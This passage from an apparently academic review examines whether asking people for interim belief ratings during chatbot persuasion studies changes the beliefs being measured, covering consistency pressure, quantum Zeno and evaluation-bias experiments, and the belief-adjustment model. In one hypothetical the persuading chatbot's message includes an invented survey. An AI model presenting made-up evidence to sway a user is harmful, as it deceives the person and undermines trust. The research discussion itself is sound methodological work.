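One then has to assume that people acted differently because they believed something different, which none of the four explanations requires. Suppose Daniel believes, at 80 out of 100, that he should get a flu vaccination. A questionnaire reminds him that he hasn't booked one, so he books it, but his belief stays at 80. A question might also raise his belief by 10 points for an afternoon without affecting vaccination records four months later, so the disappointing results of the large trials don't show that belief ratings are harmless.

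A further assumption is that asking people what they believe works like asking what they intend to do. The evidence is against this. Spangenberg and colleagues describe experiments in which questions about attitudes changed behaviour less than questions about intentions did. In one experiment, an intention question still had an effect when the choice came later, but an attitude question did not. Miles and colleagues found similar average effects for studies that measured attitudes (0.07) and studies that didn't (0.05), but many of the attitude questionnaires also asked about intentions.

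Finally, the effect would have to appear while somebody is arguing with the person. In most of these experiments, the group that wasn't asked heard nothing about the subject, so a question could have an effect just by raising it. In a conversation about the high street, even a user who isn't asked for a rating has just read several sentences about it. A rating can hardly remind that user that the issue exists, so any effect it adds must come from something else, such as having to settle on a number. Rodrigues and colleagues also note that trials which varied both the initial questions and the treatment had given no compelling evidence that the questions changed how well the treatment worked. These were trials of health programmes, but they are relevant to the worry that a rating before the conversation makes people harder to persuade.

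### A settled view and a missing one

Harriet has campaigned against closing the high street for ten years. When asked to rate the closure before the conversation, she gives it a 4, as she would have at any time in those years. The question is unlikely to change her belief, because it gives her no new information and she already thinks about the closure often. It might still change what she does, for example by reminding her to email her councillor that evening.

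Blood donors are a real case of this kind. Wood and colleagues cite two trials in which questions had a stronger effect on people who had given blood many times than on people with little or no experience. Experienced donors presumably thought well of giving blood already, so the questions probably prompted them to act on that view rather than creating it. In other studies, though, asking people whether they would buy a computer had more effect on those who had never owned one, and experience made no clear difference across all the studies. So we cannot tell from a strong effect on behaviour whose beliefs a question would change.

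Owen moved to the town last week and has never thought about its traffic. When asked to rate the closure, he considers where he might park and answers 45. He had no degree of belief about the closure before the question, so the rating could not have recorded one.

A researcher cannot tell from Owen's 45 whether the question led him to form a belief. He may have had no opinion, picked a number near the middle because the form required one, and forgotten it a moment later. If he then rates the closure at 60 after the conversation, he has formed his first opinion, not changed his mind by 15 points. Or the question may have made him think, so that he now holds a mild view against the closure and reads the chatbot's first message as a challenge to it. In that case, the question created the belief that the study goes on to track.

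There is some evidence that people form views like this. Rodrigues and colleagues cite studies in which people thought aloud while filling in questionnaires about health behaviour. Some participants formed beliefs about matters they had thought little about before. Thinking aloud shows how people arrive at an answer, but not whether the new belief lasts or affects how they respond to an argument ten minutes later. It may also encourage more thought than answering with a slider on a screen would.

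For someone like Owen, the rating before the conversation is probably the most disruptive. After reading a message or two, he will have some view whether or not anyone asks, so a later rating can change his view but not create it. The first rating may also determine which side the chatbot argues. Under the rule in PersuasionTrace, it will argue for the closure because he answered 45. If he had thought of the shops instead of the parking and answered 55, it would have argued against the closure.

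### How far the evidence reaches

Researchers cannot use the effect sizes from the meta-analyses to correct a belief trajectory. If ratings of the closure have a standard deviation of 25 points, a standardised difference of 0.06 is 1.5 points, which a researcher could ignore, but 0.24 is 6 points, almost as much as Ruth moved after each message. The size of the effect on belief is uncertain, and researchers do not agree on its direction. Being asked could keep Ruth near 30 by making her old attitude easier to recall, or move her towards an approved answer by making her uncomfortable about it. The evidence is too weak to tell which explanation is right.

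Even the lowest estimate would matter in some studies. In the eight-week experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, weekly questions with an effect of 0.06 would have changed attitudes more than the covert persuasion did (0.034).

The question-behaviour effect is therefore a reason to suspect that interim ratings change beliefs, but not enough to conclude that they have spoiled a result. Experiments that measure judgments rather than actions, minutes after an earlier answer and while new evidence is still arriving, would better indicate how much the ratings change beliefs and in which direction.

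## When an interim answer holds a belief in place

*Consistency pressure* is the pull to keep later answers in line with an earlier one. If Ruth rates the closure at 45 after the chatbot's second message, she may be reluctant to enter 60 after the third, even if it impressed her.

Falk and Zimmermann (2011), in *Preferences for Consistency*, explain this pull mainly by reputation, since people tend to see someone who keeps changing their answer as confused or weak. In their mathematical model, a person chooses twice between red and blue and gains by picking the colour that suits them. Some people know which colour that is, and others rely on hints. Suppose a hint that is right 60% of the time points to red, so the person picks red. Then a hint that is right 70% of the time points to blue. Together the hints leave a 39% chance that red is the better choice, so a sincere second answer would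 be blue. But people who know their own preference never switch, so switching would reveal that this person was unsure. They will pick red again if

$$\alpha\beta \ge 1 - 2l,$$

where $l$ is the probability they now give to red, $\alpha$ is the share of people who know their preference, and $\beta$ is how much they value appearing to be one of them, compared with choosing correctly. If half of all people know their preference, a $\beta$ of about 0.43 is enough. The person's belief has then moved from 60% to 39%, but their answer hasn't changed.

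In one of Falk and Zimmermann's estimation experiments, some participants chose one of two others for a further task, and they favoured people whose estimates had been consistent. Participants who knew that someone would choose between them gave more consistent estimates than a control group. Having an audience is unlikely to have changed what they believed about the quantity, so it probably changed what they were willing to report.

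In another experiment, participants who gave a first estimate before receiving useful information made final estimates further from that information than participants who had given no first estimate, and they earned less as a result. Falk and Zimmermann (2018), in *Information Processing and Commitment*, also found that writing down an initial estimate made people's final beliefs less accurate. They attribute this to an internal desire to be consistent, so the effect may occur even when no one else sees the estimate.

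### Three reasons for an unchanged rating

Suppose Ruth enters 45 after the second message and 45 again after the third. Her belief may have stayed at 45, perhaps because giving the number made her less open to the next argument. Or her belief may have risen to 55, but she repeated 45 to avoid seeming easily led. She may also have remembered the number and entered it again without asking herself what she now thought.

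In the notation used for error and bias, the belief $b_t$ does not change in the first case. In the other two it changes, and the error is in the answer $r_t$. The ratings are identical in all three cases, so we need a different kind of observation to tell them apart. Ruth could vote on the closure in a secret ballot, or answer a new question that depends on the same belief, such as how many Saturdays a year the street should close.

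| Why Ruth repeats 45 | Secret ballot | New question, with her name on it |
|---|---|---|
| Her belief has stopped | No sign of the third message | No sign of the third message |
| She wants to appear consistent | Her new belief shows | Her answer still fits the 45 |
| She remembers the number | Her new belief shows | Her new belief shows |

Neither test is perfect. If Ruth wants to appear consistent to herself, she may vote in line with her rating of 45 even in secret. And if her belief has stopped changing, the cause could be a weak third message rather than the rating. The ballot therefore also needs a comparison group that gave no interim ratings.

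### Twelve pieces of evidence against Mr Smith

Yearsley and Pothos (2016), in *Intermediate Judgments Inhibit Belief Updating*, tested whether people change their minds more slowly when they give verdicts along the way. They recruited 450 people through Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs to read about Mr Smith, who was on trial for murdering his flatmate, Mr Dixon. Dixon had died from an overdose of sleeping pills. The prosecution said Smith had slipped the pills into Dixon's drink, and the defence said Dixon had taken them deliberately.

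Participants then said whether Smith was likely to be guilty or innocent and wrote a brief reason. About 95% answered "innocent", and the researchers analysed only those people. They also excluded participants who failed questions about the story or didn't seem to be taking part seriously, which left 425.

Everyone then read the same 12 pieces of evidence, each of which suggested guilt only weakly on its own. *Zeno's paradox in decision making* (Yearsley and Pothos, 2016), a fuller account, lists them all. Smith had a previous conviction for assault and had recently bought the sleeping pills after complaining of insomnia. Other items, such as Dixon's recent promotion, only made suicide seem less likely.

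The researchers split the participants into six groups and gave everyone 12 pieces of evidence. Depending on their group, participants gave a verdict after every 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 or 12 pieces, so the number of verdicts per person ranged from 12 to one. They wrote a reason for each verdict, and a screen then reminded them of what they had answered.

The outcome is *survival*, the share of a group who answered "innocent" every time. Survival generally rose with the number of verdicts, but dipped in the group that gave the most.

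If the questions don't affect readers, survival (the share who answer "innocent" every time) can fall as the number of verdicts grows, but it can't rise. Anyone who would answer "innocent" at all 12 points would also answer "innocent" at the end. But some people who answer "innocent" at the end would have said "guilty" earlier, because they wavered or clicked the wrong button, and each extra verdict is another chance to record such a switch. This argument holds however people weigh evidence. Apart from chance differences between the groups, a rise therefore means that the questions affected the answers.

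The groups had only 64 to 76 people, so each share is uncertain by about 12 percentage points either way, and chance differences between groups could be fairly large. Yearsley and Pothos repeated the experiment with 581 people from another online marketplace. This time, adding one verdict halfway through made people less likely to stay with "innocent", and the share who did rose only with more verdicts. One interim question may therefore have a different effect from several.

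### A belief as a direction

Yearsley and Pothos predicted the rise using *quantum probability*, a set of rules physicists developed for calculating chances. The researchers use only the mathematics and do not claim that the brain is a quantum device.

One can picture the belief as an arrow on a map that points due east when the person is certain to answer "innocent" and due north when they are certain to answer "guilty". Each piece of evidence turns the arrow a few degrees towards north. The chance of answering "innocent" is the square of the cosine of the arrow's angle from east, so it is 1 at 0 degrees, 0.75 at 30, 0.25 at 60 and 0 at 90.

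In this model, answering also moves the arrow. If the person says "innocent", it swings back to due east, and the next piece of evidence has to start turning it again from there. If all the evidence together would turn the arrow by an angle $g$, and the person gives $N$ evenly spaced verdicts, the arrow turns by $g/N$ before each one. The chance of answering "innocent" every time is then

$$\text{survival} = \cos^{2N}\!\left(\frac{g}{N}\right).$$

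If $g$ is 60 degrees, survival is 0.25 with one verdict at the end. With two verdicts, the arrow turns 30 degrees before each, so survival is 0.75 × 0.75, or 0.56. It rises to 0.76 with four verdicts and 0.91 with twelve. The evidence is the same in every case, but asking for twelve verdicts instead of one lowers the chance that the person ever says "guilty" from 0.75 to 0.09. Physicists call the corresponding result for particles the *quantum Zeno effect*.

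The swing back to east has this effect only because evidence has little influence on someone who is nearly certain. The arrow's first 30 degrees of turn lower the chance of "innocent" by 0.25, and the next 30 lower it by 0.50. A verdict of "innocent" halfway through returns the person to the point where evidence has the least effect. In a simpler process, each half of the evidence might convert half of the people who still think Smith innocent. A quarter of those who thought him innocent at the start would then still think so at the end, whether or not anyone asked halfway.

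### Adding mistakes to the model

The ideal formula approaches 1 as verdicts become more frequent, so it can't explain the dip. The full model adds a small chance that an answer doesn't match the person's belief. It also gives each piece of evidence less weight the more the person has read since their last verdict.

This second addition explains the odd result in the repeat experiment. The effect of new evidence in that experiment faded after about six pieces. Giving a verdict at the halfway point restored the full effect, so the last six pieces changed people's minds more than they would have otherwise.

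The researchers set the model's values using only the first verdict that each group gave after reading some evidence, since no interim verdict could have affected it. (They left out one of the six data points as an outlier.) In the first experiment, the chance of a mismatched answer came to 3%. They then predicted the remaining results without further adjustment, and did the same for a rival model with the same error rate in which answering leaves the belief alone. Putting the fitted values into the two formulas gives approximately these predictions for survival:

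| Verdicts on the evidence | Answering resets the belief | Answering leaves the belief alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| 6 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| 12 | 0.61 | 0.36 |

With 12 verdicts, the resets alone would keep about 90% of people at "innocent". But with a 3% chance of error at each verdict, about a third of people give at least one mismatched answer, which lowers survival to 0.61. In the repeat experiment, where the estimated error rate was 1%, survival levelled off instead of dipping.

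A *Bayes factor* is how many times more probable the results are under one model than under another. Across the six groups in the first experiment, it favoured the quantum model by 340,000 to 1. For the successive answers of the group that gave 12 verdicts, it was 8.2 billion to 1. Both figures compare the quantum model only with a model in which answering has no effect, so they don't help decide whether a belief resets or a person dislikes contradicting themselves.

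### Whether the belief or only the verdict stayed put

A yes-or-no verdict can miss a large change in belief. Someone whose estimate of the chance that Smith is guilty rises from 10% to 45% will say "innocent" both times. Repeated "innocent" verdicts therefore can't show that people's beliefs stayed the same, only that they didn't report switching to "guilty".

Writing reasons could have had a separate effect. Participants read only the prosecution's evidence, so after the opening story the only case for the defence was the one they wrote themselves. A person who gave 12 verdicts may have written that case up to 12 times. The reminder screens also showed the previous verdict, which would encourage anyone who wanted to be consistent to stick to it.

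Because all the evidence pointed to guilt, sticking to an earlier answer looks the same as a general reluctance to convict. Frequent questions may also have led people to judge each item separately, and Dixon's savings, one of the 12 items, are weak evidence of murder on their own. Including evidence of innocence would help separate these explanations, but it could introduce evaluation bias, in which rating one item makes the rating of the next item more extreme when the two point in opposite directions.

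Yearsley and Pothos accept that an ordinary model could reproduce their results if it included memory of past answers. But they argue that it would need two special features. The memory of an earlier verdict would have to override all the evidence before it, rather than count as one more piece of evidence for innocence, and nearly certain beliefs would have to be hard to change. They suspect that such a model would be little more than a restatement of the quantum one.

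These requirements seem too strict, because they follow from matching the quantum formula exactly, and groups of about 70 people are too small to measure the true curve that precisely. A simpler account can also explain a rise in survival. Suppose that out of 100 people, 25 come to think Smith guilty during the first half of the evidence and another 25 during the second. If the researchers ask only at the end, 50 say "innocent". If they also ask halfway, 75 say "innocent" at that point. Perhaps 10 of the 25 who change their minds later still say "innocent" at the end, because they don't want to contradict what they wrote a few minutes ago. Survival is then 60 instead of 50, though the evidence has convinced the same number of people. Every participant also gave a verdict before the evidence, so this account has to assume, plausibly, that recent or repeated answers influence people more than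 a single early one.

The closest study to an independent replication suggests that memory plays a role. Perini, Gronchi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantum Zeno effect in decision-making*, had 3,241 people judge a fictional person three times, with two new clues each time. The judgments came either immediately after one another or 30 minutes apart, and some participants could see their earlier answers. Consistency fell only among people who had waited 30 minutes and couldn't see their earlier answers. If only the time between answers mattered, the delay should have reduced consistency whether or not people could see those answers. However, seeing an old answer might revive the old belief as well as the old wording. The reported comparisons also don't include people who gave no interim judgments.

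Researchers could take the public answer out of the experiment by having people consider a question silently. In *The dynamical quantum Zeno effect in quantum decision theory*, Rossi (2020) proposes a version of the murder study in which some participants consider whether they would report Smith to the police, or whether they would be willing to socialise with him, and tell nobody what they decide. A quantum model of how beliefs and intentions affect each other predicts that this would also slow the change of mind. The paper is purely theoretical. If the experiment showed this slowing, a wish to look consistent to others couldn't explain it, although a wish to be consistent in one's own eyes still could.

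### Less sensitivity to evidence after a choice

Experiments on simpler judgments give better evidence that answering changes how people use the information that follows. Talluri, Urai and colleagues analysed one such experiment in *Choices change the temporal weighting of decision evidence* (2021). Ten people watched two bursts of moving dots and estimated the average direction across both. Between the bursts, they either said whether the first had moved clockwise or anticlockwise of a reference line, or pressed a button that expressed no judgment. They learned which to do only after the first burst ended, so the instruction couldn't have affected how they watched it.

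After making a choice, people gave the first burst more weight in their final estimate and the second burst less. In another task, 20 people estimated the average of 16 numbers. Sometimes they judged halfway through whether the first eight averaged more or less than 50, and this shifted the weights in the same way. The choice made little difference to overall accuracy, because the extra weight on early evidence roughly made up for the loss of later evidence, so the effect would not have shown up in accuracy alone.

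In these tasks, people chose between two options and later estimated an angle or an average, so they could not produce the final answer by repeating the earlier one. The results in *Decisions reduce sensitivity to subsequent information* (Bronfman and colleagues, 2015) fitted a pattern in which people responded less strongly to later evidence. If people had only nudged their estimates towards the side they had chosen, the shift would have been similar whatever the later evidence was. The weaker response therefore points to a change in the judgment itself and not just in what people were willing to say.

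The loss of sensitivity varies with the evidence. Talluri, Urai and colleagues (2018), in *Confirmation Bias through Selective Overweighting of Choice-Consistent Evidence*, found that people gave more weight to later evidence when it agreed with their choice than when it contradicted it. The 2018 and 2021 papers don't independently confirm each other, because they analyse the same two datasets, and the number task comes from Bronfman and colleagues.

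In *Confirmation bias through selective readout of information encoded in human parietal cortex*, Park, Arazi and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in 30 new participants while recording their brain activity. Participants saw a disc in 12 successive positions and estimated the centre of the region it came from. Halfway through, they either judged whether that centre lay to the left or right of a line or received a hint that was right 75% of the time. Positions shown just after the choice counted for less in the final estimate if they contradicted it. The hint had a similar but weaker effect, so committing to one's own answer seems to bias the estimate more than merely having a side in mind.

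The recordings still contained precise information about the contradicting positions. People had registered this evidence but made less use of it, so Park and colleagues suggest that deliberate effort might correct the bias. If the same is true of belief ratings, someone could remember a chatbot's argument well and still be less moved by it because they had just answered a question.

These experiments lasted seconds per trial, and the participants had no stake in where the dots were going. They also show the effect of an either-or choice, and nobody in these studies gave a rating like Ruth's at the halfway point. A rating of 45 doesn't commit her to a side the way "clockwise" or "innocent" does.

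### From a verdict to a slider

A 0 to 100 slider lets Ruth go from 45 to 50 without reversing anything she has said, so it should produce less consistency pressure than a verdict. But it doesn't remove that pressure, even for small moves, because the first answers in Falk and Zimmermann's experiments were also numbers.

Ruth doesn't have to justify her rating. When she argues with the chatbot, writing that her mother can't walk far may strengthen her doubts, much as writing reasons may have strengthened participants' belief in Smith's innocence. But she would write that reply with or without a slider. In the murder study, participants wrote reasons with their verdicts, so the difference between the groups includes the effect of writing them. Comparing chat users who give ratings with those who don't would leave out most of the effect of writing arguments, because both groups write them.

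The slider could remind Ruth of her last answer by reopening at 45, or it could start blank each time. Starting blank is sensible, but Perini and colleagues' results suggest it won't help much by itself. When people made judgments in immediate succession, they stayed consistent even if they couldn't see their earlier answers, and ratings in a chat are often only a minute or two apart.

The persuader in such studies usually argues for one side, as the prosecution did. But a chatbot can answer objections, and its case may be much stronger than a dozen minor pieces of circumstantial evidence. Consistency pressure might explain some of the flat trajectories in PersuasionTrace, but other participants' beliefs did change.

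Even when a user's ratings change a lot, they may show the change happening at the wrong time. Suppose the sales figures in the first message had really moved Ruth's belief from 30 to 58. Not wanting to seem easily led, she enters 37, then 45, then 52, and reaches 59 only after the fourth message. Her final rating is accurate, but most of the recorded change follows later messages that hardly affected her, including the one with the invented survey.

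## When an interim answer exaggerates the next change

In other experiments, giving one answer made people's next answer more extreme. A researcher therefore can't assume that Ruth would have changed her belief at least as much had nobody asked her for an interim answer. That assumption would be safe if interim answers only ever held beliefs in place.

In *Sometimes it does hurt to ask*, White, Pothos and Busemeyer (2014) showed students pairs of invented adverts, one with a pleasant picture and one with an unpleasant one. Each student saw the same pair twice in the same order. Both times, they rated how the second advert made them feel, from 1 (very unhappy) to 9 (very happy). They rated the first advert on one viewing and only looked at it on the other.

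Students gave an unpleasant advert a lower score when they had rated the pleasant advert before it than when they had only looked at it, and they gave a pleasant advert a higher score when they had rated the unpleasant one before it. This effect is called the *evaluation bias*. Rating one item makes the rating of the opposite item that follows more extreme.

### Pictures and faces

In the first of the three experiments, the second advert showed the first picture again alongside an opposite one. Seeing the first picture again might have reminded students of their earlier rating, so the second experiment put a completely different picture in the second advert. The third experiment used new pictures from a database of images whose emotional tone other researchers had already checked.

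The third experiment also tested for *anchoring*, in which people's estimates move towards a number they have just seen. After some of the first adverts, 21 students saw a random rating presented as another participant's. The other 20 learned only that a computer had rated the advert. The random ratings had almost no relation to the students' ratings of the second advert.

Students who rated the first advert had also spent longer on it. In *An investigation of a quantum probability model for the constructive effect*, White, Barqué-Duran and Pothos (2016) therefore gave everyone 8.3 seconds with the first advert, whether or not they rated it. In another experiment, they replaced the adverts with photographs of celebrities, and students rated how trustworthy each celebrity was.

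The table gives the average rating of the second item, first when people hadn't rated the item before it and then when they had. The effect sizes in brackets describe changes within the same person, so they aren't comparable with those for the question-behaviour effect.

| Experiment | People analysed | Negative item second | Positive item second |
|---|---|---|---|
| First picture shown again (2014) | 50 | 4.34 → 4.04 (0.31) | 4.60 → 4.94 (0.34) |
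| Different picture (2014) | 20 | 4.36 → 3.81 (1.03) | 5.60 → 6.63 (1.06) |
| New set of pictures (2014) | 41 | 2.60 → 2.43 (0.37) | 5.52 → 6.29 (0.67) |
| Equal time (2016) | 23 | 3.77 → 3.34 (0.55) | 6.07 → 6.76 (0.79) |
| Celebrities (2016) | 52 | 4.54 → 4.36 (0.3) | 5.85 → 6.02 (0.3) |

All ten differences are in the expected direction, although the fall from 2.60 to 2.43 has a p-value of about 0.06. The celebrity result comes from 52 of 81 students. The researchers dropped 22 because their ratings of the first celebrity in each pair didn't show the expected contrast, so the result applies mainly to people who saw that contrast.

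The bias was weaker when students could answer only "happy" or "unhappy". After judging an unpleasant advert, they called the pleasant one happy 93% of the time, compared with 86% when they had only looked at the unpleasant one. When the pleasant advert came first, they called the unpleasant one happy 18% of the time after judging the first advert and 23% after only looking at it, a difference that could be chance.

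These results don't show whether the feeling changed or only the number. A student who has just entered a 7 for a pleasant picture may choose a 3 for an unpleasant one to make the difference clear, though a 4 would have described the feeling just as well. The anchoring test makes it unlikely that just any number on the screen would have this effect, but people may treat their own ratings differently. In the notation used earlier, the bias could lie in $b_t$ or in $c_t$.

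### Managers and clinicians

Students looking at adverts have little reason to answer carefully. White, Pothos and Jarrett (*The cost of asking*, 2020) looked for the bias in four workplace surveys of 868 managers and other professionals from 84 organisations. Respondents thought about the general state of their organisation and then rated their business unit's strategy from 1 to 7. They did this twice, with 88 other questions in between, and on one occasion they also rated the organisation.

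The researchers couldn't decide in advance who would feel good or bad about an employer, so they sorted people by their answers. In the first survey, 41 people rated their strategy below their organisation. Their average strategy rating was 4.46 when they had rated the organisation first and 5.15 when they hadn't. For the 97 who rated their strategy above their organisation, the averages were 5.91 and 5.35. Both differences fit the evaluation bias, and the other three surveys showed the same pattern.

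However, random error could also produce this pattern, just as it can look like persuasion when the persuader's side depends on a first rating. A manager who happens to rate her strategy low when she also rates the organisation lands in the first group. Her other strategy rating will tend to be higher, so rating the organisation will seem to have lowered her opinion of the strategy. White and colleagues argue that the sorting can't create the bias, because you can't tell how someone's two strategy ratings compare from the fact that they rated the strategy below the organisation. That would be true only if the ratings contained no random error. The surveys are therefore much weaker evidence than the picture experiments, in which the researchers chose the order.

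*Constructive biases in clinical judgment* (Wojciechowski, Izydorczyk and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to tracking one belief. In the study, 37 clinical psychologists, 36 psychiatrists and 33 psychology students in Poland read case descriptions in two halves and judged how likely it was that the patient had an eating disorder. Some judged after each half and others only at the end.

When the first half described symptoms and the second half suggested health, people who had judged the first half ended with a lower estimate of disorder than people who had not. When the healthy half came first, the extra judgment made no detectable difference. The psychologists and psychiatrists were no less prone to the bias than the students.

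In the four cases where symptoms came first, people who answered twice gave final judgments averaging only 0.24 to 0.42 on a scale from 0 (healthy) to 1 (disordered). That is surprisingly low for patients whose symptoms they had just read about. They may have thought the repeated question was about only the second half of the case, since they had already answered it for the first. Ruth might likewise rate only the latest message when she is asked again how much she supports closing the high street.

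### A theory that allows both directions

White and her collaborators used quantum probability to predict the evaluation bias. The same mathematics predicted that repeated verdicts would keep readers of the murder story at "innocent". The opposite predictions come from different assumptions about where the belief starts.

In the arrow picture, due east now stands for certainty of answering "pleasant" and due north for certainty of answering "unpleasant". The researchers' assumptions put the arrow south of east after a pleasant advert, say by 20 degrees. If the unpleasant advert then turns the arrow 60 degrees towards north, it ends at 40 degrees north of east, where the chance of answering "unpleasant" is 0.41. Rating the pleasant advert before seeing the unpleasant one moves the arrow to due east. The same turn then takes it to 60 degrees, where the chance is 0.75.

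Now suppose the arrow starts 20 degrees *north* of east. Without a rating, it ends at 80 degrees, where the chance of "unpleasant" is 0.97. A rating swings it back to east, so it reaches only 60 degrees and the chance falls to 0.75. The rating therefore makes the next reaction milder. White and colleagues choose the first arrangement so that an unpleasant advert always turns the arrow away from the pleasant one. Their choice is reasonable, but no separate measurement shows where a person's arrow starts.

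### The belief-adjustment model

An older theory explains how a question could change a final belief without quantum mathematics. In 1992, the psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published the *belief-adjustment model*, in which people start from their current belief and adjust it for new evidence. In a simple version, the belief after item $k$ is

$$b_k = b_{k-1} + w\,(s_k - b_{k-1}).$$

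Here $s_k$ is the position the evidence supports, from 0 to 1, and $w$ is the weight the person gives that evidence. When $w$ is 0.5, each item moves the belief halfway from its current value to $s_k$.

The model has two modes. In the *step-by-step* mode, people adjust their belief after every item. In the *end-of-sequence* mode, they adjust it once, after seeing and combining all the items.

Suppose a resident's belief about closing the high street starts at 0.5, and the resident gives each argument a weight of 0.5. A strong argument in favour ($s = 1$) raises the belief to 0.75. An equally strong argument against ($s = 0$) then halves it to 0.375. In the reverse order, the belief falls to 0.25 and then rises to 0.625. If the resident weighs both arguments together at the end, they cancel out and the belief stays at 0.5.

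| How the resident weighs the arguments | After the first | Final belief |
|---|---|---|
| Step by step, for then against | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| Step by step, against then for | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| Together at the end | no adjustment yet | 0.5 |

The later argument has more influence because the earlier one has moved the belief further from the position the later one supports. The argument against would have lowered a belief of 0.5 by 0.25, but it lowers a belief of 0.75 by 0.375. Psychologists call it a *recency effect* when later items have more influence, and a *primacy effect* when earlier items do.

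Asking a question after each message can therefore shift the final belief if it switches people from the end-of-sequence mode to the step-by-step mode. In the example, the shift is 12.5 points on a 100-point scale, down or up depending on which side spoke last. The belief itself changes, even if the resident answers every question honestly and precisely.

The size of the shift depends heavily on the weights. In the version White and colleagues fitted to their workplace surveys, evidence against a proposition counts for more when the current belief is high, and evidence in favour counts for more when it is low. With their settings, the argument in favour still raises the belief from 0.5 to 0.75, but the argument against then has a weight of 0.75 and lowers the belief to about 0.19. The question therefore shifts the final belief by 31 points instead of 12.5.

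When all the arguments favour one side, their order doesn't have to matter. An argument with a weight of 0.5 halves the distance between the belief and 1, and one with a weight of 0.2 reduces it by a fifth. A resident who starts at 0.5 ends at 0.8 whichever argument comes first. The two modes also give the same result if the resident gives the combined arguments a weight of 0.6.

The model doesn't give a clear prediction for the evaluation bias. In 2014, White and colleagues argued that it predicted that rating the first advert would have no effect. But in the 2020 paper, the model with changing weights fitted the survey answers about as well as the quantum model did.

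### Whether questions make people update step by step

The model predicts a disturbance only if people who aren't asked wait until the end to update their belief. Hogarth and Einhorn's own review gives some evidence that they do. White and colleagues report that it found recency in all 16 studies that asked for a judgment after each item, and primacy in 19 of 27 that asked only at the end. But Hogarth and Einhorn also expected people to update step by step without being asked when the material is complex, because remembering everything until the end is hard. In that case, a question wouldn't change how they update.

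*Speak Last and Step-by-Step* (Qiao and Lagnado, 2025) tested this with 159 participants, using a criminal case that had four pieces of prosecution evidence and four of defence evidence. One group estimated the probability of guilt after every piece. The other read each side's four pieces together and gave an estimate after each set.

In the group that answered after every piece, the average final estimate was 0.67 when the prosecution came last and 0.48 when the defence came last. In the other group, the order made no clear difference. In a second study, 93 people judged the first side's evidence piece by piece and the second side's all at once. The order again made no clear difference (0.61 against 0.55), so the recency effect seems to depend on whether people judge the last side's evidence piece by piece or all at once.

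This is the best evidence that the mode matters, but it doesn't isolate the effect of asking for a rating. The first group both received the evidence in pieces and answered after each piece, and either could have made them update step by step. A chatbot's messages also arrive one at a time, and the user normally has to think of a reply to each, so many users may already be updating step by step without being asked for ratings. The second group gave one interim estimate, between the two sides, and showed no order effect, so a single question partway through may not be enough to change the mode.

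Qiao and Lagnado also asked people how likely each piece of evidence would be if the defendant were guilty and if the defendant were innocent. They combined these answers with each person's previous estimate using *Bayes' rule*, the standard formula for updating a probability. The estimates people gave after each piece of evidence generally followed the rule. But people who judged each side as a whole and heard the defence last gave an average estimate of 0.50, when their own answers implied 0.63. Interim questions may therefore help people to reason, but a researcher who asks them is no longer measuring what happens in an ordinary conversation.

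Two sets of experiments on the model found that order matters mainly when the evidence conflicts. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process*, by Tubbs, Messier and Knechel, reports no effect of order when the evidence was all favourable or all unfavourable. In two further experiments with mixed evidence, order affected people who answered step by step. In one of these, it also affected people who answered only at the end, so some people seem to update as they go without being asked. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports larger recency effects when the conflicting items were further apart, and also reports recency among participants who had training to help them understand the task.

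### Asking language models how confident they are

An experiment on language models also found that asking a question can make beliefs easier to change. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) tested six models on 1,236 yes-or-no questions about general facts, medical research and hate speech. Another model wrote up to four rounds of messages arguing for the wrong answer. After each round, the researchers checked the tested model's answer with a question they kept out of the conversation, so that it couldn't influence later rounds.

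In a second version, the models also had to state their confidence from 0 to 5 when they answered. In 12 of the 18 combinations of model and question set, they gave up correct answers more readily than before. The researchers had expected the opposite, because psychologists have found that people who repeatedly express an attitude can become harder to persuade. On hate speech, GPT-4o-mini's resistance score fell from 88% to 62% in the basic condition, which used no added persuasion tactics. Two of the smaller models, Llama 3.2-3B and Mistral 7B, mostly became more resistant.

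Huang and colleagues suggest that stating a confidence may bring out hidden uncertainty, or that the extra task may make it harder to hold on to an answer. They didn't test these explanations against each other.

The study examined models, not people, and the psychological research that Huang and colleagues cite suggests the opposite effect in humans. Researchers who estimate the effect of interim questions using simulated participants and apply it to people could therefore get its direction wrong as well as its size.

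### Why the effects go in different directions

The experiments on people differ in several ways that might explain why answering sometimes holds a judgment back and sometimes exaggerates the next one.

| Experiment | Evidence after the interim answer | Interim answer | Written reasons | Effect of answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murder story | All points to guilt | Verdict | Yes | Usually less change |
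| Moving dots and averages | May agree or conflict | Mostly a choice between two options | No | Later evidence counts for less |
| Numerical estimates | Useful information | Number | No | Final estimate further from the information |
| Adverts | Opposite in tone | Rating from 1 to 9 | No | Next rating more extreme |
| Eating-disorder cases | Opposite half of the case | Rating from 1 to 10 | No | Lower final estimate, in one order only |
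| Criminal case | Four pieces from each side | Probability and verdict | No | Last side counts for more |

Answering may slow change when the evidence is one-sided and exaggerate it when the evidence is mixed. This fits the results from the murder story, the adverts, the eating-disorder cases and the criminal case. But although the murder evidence all pointed one way, every piece contradicted the answer participants had just given, "innocent". In that respect, they were like a student who rates a pleasant advert and then sees an unpleasant one. The experiments with dots are harder still to explain this way, because people gave less weight to later evidence that contradicted their choice.

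Another possibility is that choosing a side commits people to it in a way that giving a rating doesn't. This fits the results from the murder story and the dots. But in Falk and Zimmermann's experiments, giving a first numerical estimate also made people revise their views less, and when White and colleagues replaced the nine-point scale with two options, the evaluation bias weakened but didn't reverse.

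Having to justify an answer could also matter, because writing reasons for Smith's innocence could plausibly make people more sure of it. None of these experiments compared people who justified their interim answers with people who gave the same answers without reasons. Qiao and Lagnado's participants thought carefully about each piece of evidence and still showed recency, but they were estimating the strength of the evidence rather than defending a verdict.

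The table leaves out whether people judge the same thing each time, which may be just as important. Pressure to be consistent can affect a second verdict on the same defendant, because changing the verdict means changing one's mind, whereas calling one advert pleasant and the next unpleasant isn't inconsistent. This would explain much of the contrast between the adverts and the murder story, but not the criminal case, where people judged one defendant throughout and the last side still counted for more.

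A conversation with a chatbot combines these conditions. The chatbot may argue for only one side, but Ruth supplies the other side herself when she writes that her mother can't walk far. Like the jurors, she judges one proposition throughout, but she rates it on a scale and doesn't have to justify the number, although her replies may contain reasons anyway.

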